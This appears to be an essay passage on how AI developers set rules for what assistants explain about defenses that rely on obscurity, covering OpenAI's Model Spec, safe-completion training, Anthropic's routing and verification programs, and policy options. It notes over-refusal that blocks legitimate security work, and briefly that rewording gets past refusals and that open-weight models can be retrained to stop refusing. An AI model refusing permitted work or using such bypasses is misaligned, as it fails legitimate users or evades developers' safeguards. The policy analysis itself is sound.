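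Researchers would also need to know when the advice began. The Kia videos became popular in a particular month, so Rollins could compare thefts before and after. Assistants' answers are private and change gradually with each new model. A developer could provide a similar date by recording when its assistant began or stopped answering a certain kind of question. Outside researchers could then compare crimes that depend on that knowledge with similar crimes that don't. They would need the developer's records to learn how many people had asked, and those records raise privacy problems.

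There is just as little evidence on how much assistants' advice helps defenders. Uplift trials of weapons planning measure only what an attacker would gain. They leave out the owners who replace a weak lock after an assistant warns them, and the patients who are less frightened going into an assessment because they know roughly what to expect. A developer who has figures only for the risk may be too quick to have an assistant refuse.

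Researchers could easily close part of this gap by recruiting people who own a lock with a known weakness and dividing them at random into two groups. An assistant would tell both groups that the lock is unsafe and which models are better, but would explain to only one group, in general terms, how the weakness works. A month later, the researchers would count how many people in each group had bought another lock. If the numbers were about the same, assistants could leave out the explanation with little harm to owners. If many more people bought another lock after hearing the explanation, leaving it out would mean that more owners kept unsafe locks, and developers could weigh that harm against the risk of teaching thieves.

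## What developers tell their assistants to do

Nobody has run such an experiment, so developers have to decide without it how much their assistants should explain. Some publish their decisions. OpenAI's Model Spec, which tells the company's models not to obey instructions hidden in files, also has rules on hazardous information and privacy. These are "root" rules, meaning that neither users nor businesses that build on the models can switch them off.

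### Rules on hazards and privacy

In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant not to give "detailed, actionable steps" for activities that are illicit, could harm people or property, or could lead to large-scale harm. If information has both harmful and legitimate uses, the assistant should give neutral facts and leave out step-by-step instructions, calculations and strategic advice that could make harm more likely. For example, it may describe methamphetamine in general terms and explain its dangers, but may not give quantities or temperatures for making it, even to someone interested in its history.

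This gives a sensible result for the owner of a bicycle lock. The assistant can say that the lock has a known flaw and recommend a better lock, but it can't explain how to open the flawed one.

OpenAI also tells its assistant to refuse users who reveal a bad purpose, even if they ask for information it would give someone else, because helping would implicitly endorse what they plan to do. The assistant should work out the volume of a "spherical bomb" as a geometry exercise, but not for someone who wants to know how much explosive to buy. If the purpose is unclear, it should usually assume the best and answer. It must never ask about a user's purpose in order to decide whether to refuse, because that would reward whoever invents the best story. It can still ask questions for other reasons, such as to find out whether an abuser might be reading the conversation.

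The privacy rule is stricter about public information. The assistant must not provide private or sensitive details about people "even if the information is available somewhere online". It can give out a mayor's office number but not a personal one. If a company asks for a list of another firm's staff with their home addresses and credit card numbers, the assistant should leave out the addresses and card numbers even if they have already leaked. The rule protects the practical obscurity that the US Supreme Court recognized in the Medico case.

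It makes sense to protect personal details more strictly than facts about products. Telling owners about a flawed lock may lead them to replace it, but giving a stranger someone's home address rarely helps the person who lives there. In Swire's terms, disclosing personal details usually has almost no help-the-defender effect.

OpenAI does not tell the assistant in any of these rules to consider whether a defense depends on being little known. The hazard rule is about how detailed the steps are and what they are for, but a single sentence containing no steps can ruin some defenses. It could reveal which of several memory tasks is the check for feigning, or which file on a network is a decoy. An assistant might still withhold such a fact as a "strategic insight", but it would have to recognize that the defense depends on secrecy.

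OpenAI comes closer to the idea in an exception to the hazard rule. The assistant may translate, summarize or reformat restricted material that the user has pasted into the conversation, because someone who already has the material gains little from this. The help-the-attacker effect rests on the same reasoning. The assistant may not fill in missing parts, correct instructions meant for harm, or fetch the material from a link. Aggregation makes this exception harder to justify. A user who pastes in four forum posts and asks for one summary already has every fact, but the summary may be much easier to use.

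OpenAI has updated the document twice since then, in December 2025 and August 2026. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) list no change to the hazard or privacy rules in either edition, though both included small edits that the notes don't describe.

Anthropic's published rules for security work also depend on purpose and permission. *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the company's looser limits for approved security workers, who still may not use its models for extortion, mass destruction of data, physical damage or anything with a stated malicious intent. In its terms for a similar program, OpenAI forbids breaking into computer systems maliciously or without authorization. Neither company lists a separate category of harm for weakening a defense by explaining it.

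### From refusal to safe completion

A model that has learned only to answer fully or refuse has difficulty following rules that call for neutral facts without dangerous detail. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show this using o3, an OpenAI model trained that way. They asked it twice for the same technical details about igniting a firework composition from a distance. It answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise and refused when the wording sounded slightly more suspicious. A thief could get past such a model by rewording the question.

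OpenAI's newer method, safe completion, trains a model to give the most useful answer that stays within its limits. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. It then practices on many requests, and other models score each answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for safety. The reward is

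reward = helpfulness × safety.

Suppose someone asks how thieves open a certain lock, and the reward is the helpfulness score multiplied by the safety score. With invented scores, full instructions might get 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might get 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. Advice on which locks resist the trick might get 0.7 and 1, for a reward of 0.7, so the model learns to prefer it to the first two. But an answer that reveals slightly too much might get 1 and 0.8, for a reward of 0.8, the highest of the four. Whether the model learns to protect a small defense that one detail can ruin therefore depends largely on how heavily the scoring model penalizes small disclosures.

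OpenAI also changed its standard for safety. Its models used to refuse anything that looked like a request for advice on wrongdoing. Under the new policy, an answer is unsafe if it would make a harmful act materially easier to commit, whether through instructions, troubleshooting, sensitive data or ideas. For example, Yuan and colleagues say that a model asked about car thieves' most effective strategies may give only a broad overview of commonly known methods.

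The policy's "commonly known" standard is close to a test of how much attackers would learn. It also leaves the hardest judgment to the model. In 2021, for example, a model would have had to decide whether the method for stealing Kias was commonly known.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of one model that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which OpenAI trained with safe completion. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy judged answers to 2,000 requests from ChatGPT users on topics related to illicit behavior.

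| Model | Safety training | Answers judged safe | Comparisons won on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test model | Refusal | 87% | 30% |
| Test model | Safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | Refusal | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | Safe completion | 90% | 56% |

In the remaining comparisons, reviewers judged the two answers equally helpful. Unsafe answers also became less serious. On 620 requests related to dangerous biology, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. Those two models differ in many other ways, so safe completion may explain only part of the difference. In automated grading of the two test models, the one trained on safe completion did slightly worse on openly malicious requests about illicit acts, though the researchers think its extra failures were minor.

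The results are good evidence that a model can be more helpful without looking less safe. They are weaker evidence about defenses that depend on being little known, because nobody tried to use the answers. A reviewer who had never heard of validity tests might see nothing wrong with an answer that revealed how such a test works.

Some researchers want assistants to keep refusing clearly but also offer explanations and constructive alternatives, and *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a way to steer a model's refusals in that direction. This would suit someone misjudged by a psychological test, because the assistant could withhold the scoring method and still suggest where to get help.

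### Stronger models for people the developer has checked

Safe completion gives a network defender and a burglar the same limited answer to the same question. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (August 2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates from leading models. Developers have responded with restricted access, which means giving fuller answers or stronger models only to people whose identity or purpose they have checked.

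The most exclusive example is Project Glasswing, whose members had access to Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026 and later to its successor, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that this access gave them time to find and fix flaws before attackers or the public got similar models.

When Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public in June, it added automated checks on every request. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says that Claude Fable 5 and its successors pass certain requests to a weaker Opus model. These include requests for offensive hacking techniques, a large share of requests in sensitive areas of biology, and requests for a few kinds of AI development. The user sees a notice, and a label shows which model answered.

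With this kind of routing, the weaker model can still repeat a known trick, unless its own safeguards stop it, but it is less able to find a new one. Routing therefore protects defenses whose weaknesses nobody has found yet more than those whose weaknesses are already in a forum post.

The checks also flag legitimate work. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and expected some legitimate requests to go to the weaker model. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a page the user didn't write can trigger them.

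According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, Anthropic said the switch to the weaker model happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average doesn't show how often it happened to security workers. If they accounted for 4% of sessions and the switch happened in every one, the overall figure could still be below 5%. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told the news site CSO that routine work such as responding to intrusions went to the weaker model.

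Workers who need more help from an assistant can apply to programs that check who they are. Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program to three levels in October 2026, and OpenAI runs a similar program called Daybreak.

| Level | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive work | Defense Access, for individuals and organizations | Daybreak Blue, for adults and organizations |
| Authorized attacks on systems | Red Team Access, for organizations only, up to 75 people each | Daybreak Red, for organizations, with rare exceptions |
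| Most sensitive work or models | Specialized Access, up to 25 people each, reviewed with the US government | GPT-6 Cyber, which needs separate approval |

An individual who applies to Anthropic needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations that want Red Team Access also need evidence of their work, such as testers' certifications, and must attest to security measures, including background checks on staff. Both companies can still block requests from approved users.

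How much help OpenAI's models give with advanced attacks depends heavily on the user's level of access. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only with Red access, completed 95.0%. Blue is the level open to individuals. It may still be useful for the work OpenAI designed it for, such as analyzing malicious software, but an independent researcher who needs help with advanced attacks gets almost none from it.

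### Reaching defenders without reaching attackers

Restricted access is one answer to Swire's information-sharing problem because it lets an assistant share information within a closed group, which it can't do when it talks to strangers. This works fairly well for computer security because outsiders can verify defenders' employers, business registrations and professional certificates.

Anthropic also helps defenders it has not checked so closely. It reasons that the greatest risk comes from letting people direct the model themselves, so a business customer can have Mythos 5 scan its own software and list flaws with suggested fixes, but cannot ask the model to write an attack. This resembles telling owners to replace a lock without explaining how thieves open it. The protection is less complete, though, because a list of unfixed flaws would be valuable to an attacker who could pass off someone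 else's code as their own. Anthropic has also set aside $35 million in usage credits for organizations that help secure open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain.

The programs leave out some skilled defenders. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) said the company considers whether a government could force an organization to share its access, and is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police. Honest organizations in some countries may therefore have little chance of being accepted. A small testing firm without recognized credentials must have been registered for at least a year. OpenAI doesn't accept individuals under 18, and Anthropic's program isn't available to people on its free plan.

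Approval also takes time. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team Access applications in two weeks, but waits are currently longer. Someone who discovers an intruder tonight and has not already applied will have to use the ordinary model.

The largest excluded group is everyone who is not a security professional. No program verifies bicycle owners, and a receipt for a lock would prove little because a thief can buy the same one. An abuse victim may be unable to show her passport because her partner has hidden it, or she may be afraid to leave a record of asking for help. Psychologists would be easier to include because they hold licenses, so a developer could let an assistant discuss validity tests with them in detail. That would not help someone who got a wrong result on a test and can't afford an expert.

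The developer still needs a policy on what the assistant should tell these strangers. Three policies are plausible: share whatever is public, withhold whatever would weaken a defense, or decide based on who would benefit.

### Answering whatever is public

Refusing to repeat a public fact mainly keeps it from people who don't know where to look. A determined thief will search for it, while an owner who only wanted to know whether to buy another lock may give up. If the assistant may repeat anything a person could lawfully look up, it doesn't have to guess who is honest. Anyone can also search for the same fact to check whether the assistant followed the policy.

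The policy also limits the developer's power over what adults can learn. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) committed the company to people's freedom to "explore, debate, and create with AI without arbitrary restrictions". OpenAI later said it imposes rules that could limit intellectual freedom only when it believes they are necessary for the broad range of people who use its models.

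But as the Kia thefts and the tests on anonymous writers showed, public facts can still be little known or too scattered for most people to use. OpenAI itself rejects the policy for personal details in its privacy rule. A developer could limit the policy to facts that are already widely known, but the assistant would then have to estimate how many attackers know each one, and the policy would lose the simplicity that made it attractive.

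### Withholding whatever would weaken a defense

Someone who asks an assistant how a validity test works may be honest, but if the answer spreads, the test becomes less reliable for every later patient. A developer that doesn't know how much harm an answer would do has reason to have its assistant withhold it for now, because the developer can relax a rule later but can't make people forget a method they have learned.

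Secrecy about a product's weaknesses can protect a negligent manufacturer. Kia and Hyundai offered no repair for their easily stolen cars until the thefts became a scandal. If assistants kept quiet about every such weakness, a company could leave a product unrepaired without hurting its sales, and the makers of the worst products would benefit most.

An assistant can answer much of this objection by disclosing that a weakness exists but withholding how to exploit it. Owners then know enough to complain, demand a refund or buy something else. But a maker can deny a vague warning more easily than a demonstration, which is why some researchers publish full details. The assistant should therefore at least direct people to reports by regulators, insurers or researchers, even if some include details it would not write itself.

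Developers of open-weight models publish the trained model, so anyone can run it on their own equipment and retrain it to stop refusing. OpenAI released two such models in August 2025 for organizations that want to run and customize models themselves. In a cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI writes that the most advanced hacking abilities are unlikely to remain concentrated. Other companies' assistants may also answer instead of refusing, as several did when Lyu and colleagues asked for messages justifying abuse.

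Suppose that 95 owners and 5 thieves ask how a lock fails, and the assistant refuses them all. If a tenth of the owners and three of the thieves then get the answer from an open-weight model, the refusal has kept the method from two thieves and about 86 owners. If each thief adds four thefts a year, as in the invented city, the refusal prevents eight a year. That may be worth it if the assistant has told the owners to replace the lock, because most of them need nothing more. Otherwise, the eight thefts prevented must be weighed against all the bicycles still secured with a bad lock.

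Some attackers won't bother to set up another model, especially if they are only curious or acting on impulse. Refusals probably stop more teenagers than professional thieves, and they will stop fewer of both as open-weight models become easier to use.

### Deciding by who gains

The third policy applies Swire's two effects to each part of an answer. The assistant separates the details the likely honest user needs from those that mainly help an attacker. It would tell a Kia owner about the free ignition guard but not how to get around the software update, and it would tell anyone all about Ask for Angela. This policy can recommend openness for one defense and silence for another without treating either as the default, and a model can use safe completion to carry it out.

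It also deals better with negligent makers than a general rule of silence does. A maker's embarrassment does not count as harm to a defender, and the pressure that publicity puts on the maker counts as a benefit to owners.

The gains are hard to estimate. Shostack thought this was true even for defenders, and an assistant usually has less information about the defense than they do. OpenAI points out that a model can use only what appears in the current interaction, which rarely includes the user's full situation or the safeguards that exist elsewhere. If the model decides case by case, it may tell one owner what it refuses to tell another, and neither can predict the answer or contest it. It may also tell more to people who write confidently than to people who are frightened or write in a second language.

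OpenAI uses this kind of uncertainty as an argument for written rules, which let developers decide many similar cases in advance. A developer could write a rule for each kind of defense after consulting locksmiths, psychologists and domestic violence advocates and deciding what honest users need. It could change the rule when the weakness is repaired or becomes widely known. The assistant would then only have to recognize the kind of defense, which is easier than estimating how many thieves know a trick.

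If a developer's published rules named the products whose weaknesses its assistant would not discuss, thieves would know which products to target. The developer can avoid this by publishing the kinds of defense the rules cover and the reasons for each rule, without naming products that have unrepaired weaknesses. Outsiders could then criticize the reasons, but they would find it harder to check whether the developer had applied them fairly to a particular maker.
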